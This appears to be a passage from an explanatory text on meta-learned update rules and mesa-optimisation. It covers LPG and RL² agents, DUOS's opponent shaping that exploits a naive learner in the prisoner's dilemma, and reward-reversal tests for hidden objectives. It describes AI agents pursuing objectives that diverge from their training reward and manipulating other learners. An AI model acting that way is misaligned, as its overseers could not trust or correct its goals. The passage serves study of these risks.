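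The learned rule is the agent's base optimiser, so Hubinger and colleagues' argument about doors applies as it would with a human-designed rule. They point out that a table which learns each output independently can never be a mesa-optimiser, which excludes many of LPG's grid-world agents. A deep network with memory could in principle learn to search, but this might bring less benefit because the rule already adapts the network's weights to the task. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that built-in optimisation can have this effect.

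A learned rule makes it harder to tell whether an agent's objective differs from the one it was trained on. Standard policy-gradient updates increase expected return, so researchers can compare the agent's objective with that. Nobody specified what LPG's updates increase, so researchers would first have to work that out.

The two routes also differ in how long a mistaken objective would last. If an RL² network learns in meta-training to seek red objects, that preference is stored in its frozen weights and affects every later task. LPG's rule can't store a preference for red, so one of its agents could develop the preference, but the next would start without it. This is an advantage of LPG for objectives tied to what an agent sees, but the rule could still carry over a more general bias, such as one towards early rewards.

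### A rule that influences other learners

What a rule favours becomes more concrete when its agent interacts with another learner. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) meta-trained a rule called DUOS for this setting in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*. *Opponent shaping* means choosing one's own updates to steer what the opponent learns.

Their main example is the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 3. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing. The agent's policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. After a 20-round match, the frozen rule uses the agent's experience and payoffs to adjust these probabilities. The rule never receives the opponent's policy,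 weights or rewards.

The outer loop scored the rule by its agent's performance over lifetimes of 100 matches, so an update could get credit for its later effects on the opponent. The opponent was a copy in 40% of the lifetimes and a *naive learner* in another 40%. A naive learner adjusts its policy after each match as if the other player's policy were fixed. The remaining opponents almost always cooperated or almost always defected.

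In tests against a naive learner, both players initially cooperated in about half of the rounds. After 50 matches, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4%. When Lee and colleagues repeated the lifetimes with DUOS using its final policy from the first match, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. DUOS's success therefore depended on the sequence of its policies, which is good evidence that its updates influenced what the opponent learned.

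The result doesn't show that the rule has an objective other than reward, because the designers trained it to maximise its own agent's lifetime return, and exploiting a naive learner achieves that. When DUOS played against copies of itself, cooperation reached 99.8% in the final rounds, but the outer loop had credited both copies with the average of their returns during meta-training, which directly encourages cooperation. The result also doesn't show that the rule plans. The outer loop could have found a fixed pattern of updates that works on naive learners, much as it could find a formula for a bandit.

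Results from different games show that inferring an objective from the rule's behaviour would be unreliable. In the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS earned less than its opponent in six of eight pairings but had the highest average reward in the tournament. Lee and colleagues then used the same rule in Stag Hunt, where two players who choose Stag earn 4 each, but a player who chooses Hare against Stag earns 3 and the other earns nothing. DUOS outscored every opponent but came only fifth in average reward. The Stag Hunt results alone might suggest that the rule aims to beat its opponent, but the prisoner's dilemma results contradict this. A simpler explanation is that its behaviour transferred imperfectly to Stag Hunt. In a similar tournament without one of the competitors, a rule trained on Stag Hunt scored 0.25 more per round.

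Shaping also depended on the form of the update rule. In Coin Game, a more complicated task on a grid, the rule could only rescale an ordinary policy-gradient step. The outer loop left the step almost unchanged, and DUOS learned like a standard agent. In the matrix games, the agent is too simple to contain a search, because its policy consists of five probabilities. Any planning would have to happen in the update rule, whose memory lasts the whole lifetime.

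### A thought experiment: reversing the reward

Suppose a researcher freezes the meta-parameters after meta-training and then reverses the reward, so that whatever earned points now loses them. Whether the learner changes its behaviour is not straightforward evidence of whether reward is its objective.

| Learner | Expected result | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| RL² trained on bandits with random arms; wins and losses trade places | Finds the arm that now pays more | Whether it searches or follows a learned formula |
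| The same network; a reward of 1 becomes −1 | Hard to predict | Whether a failure reflects its objective or an unfamiliar input |
| RL² trained where hearts are always good and traps always bad | Keeps collecting hearts | Whether it has a habit or searches for hearts |
| LPG's rule with a new agent | Learns to collect traps | Whether the rule represents reward as an objective |
| An agent that LPG trained before the reversal | Collects hearts at first, then changes | Whether it ever had an objective |

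Swapping wins and losses turns an arm that pays out with probability 0.8 into one that pays out with probability 0.2. Training included many such arms, so success would show only that the network can still do an ordinary training task.

The third case resembles a real result, in which Kirsch and colleagues' recurrent network kept collecting hearts after they had become harmful. This behaviour doesn't show whether the network is a mesa-optimiser, because a policy that moves towards hearts out of habit would do the same as a mesa-optimiser that scores its plans by the number of hearts.

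A new LPG agent should adapt because nothing in the rule refers to hearts or traps, and the rule was trained on tasks that included negative rewards. This shows that the rule is neutral between the two objects, but not that it represents reward as a goal.

An agent that has learned to collect hearts will take time to change its behaviour, even if it has no internal objective. For example, the one-weight bandit agent pulls the left arm 95% of the time at w = 3. If every left pull now earns −1 and every right pull earns 0, the agent needs 24 left pulls before it prefers the right arm. This delay comes entirely from the size of its updates. If the researcher stopped the updates, the agent would prefer the left arm indefinitely.

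In a second test of the network that keeps collecting hearts, the researcher could block its usual routes with walls and see whether it finds new ones while still losing points. If it did, its skill would have generalised to the new layout, but its apparent objective would not have adjusted to the new reward. That combination is the main safety concern, whatever the mechanism. To establish that the network is a mesa-optimiser, the researcher would also have to find where it scores possible routes and check that lowering the score of its preferred route makes it take the next best one.
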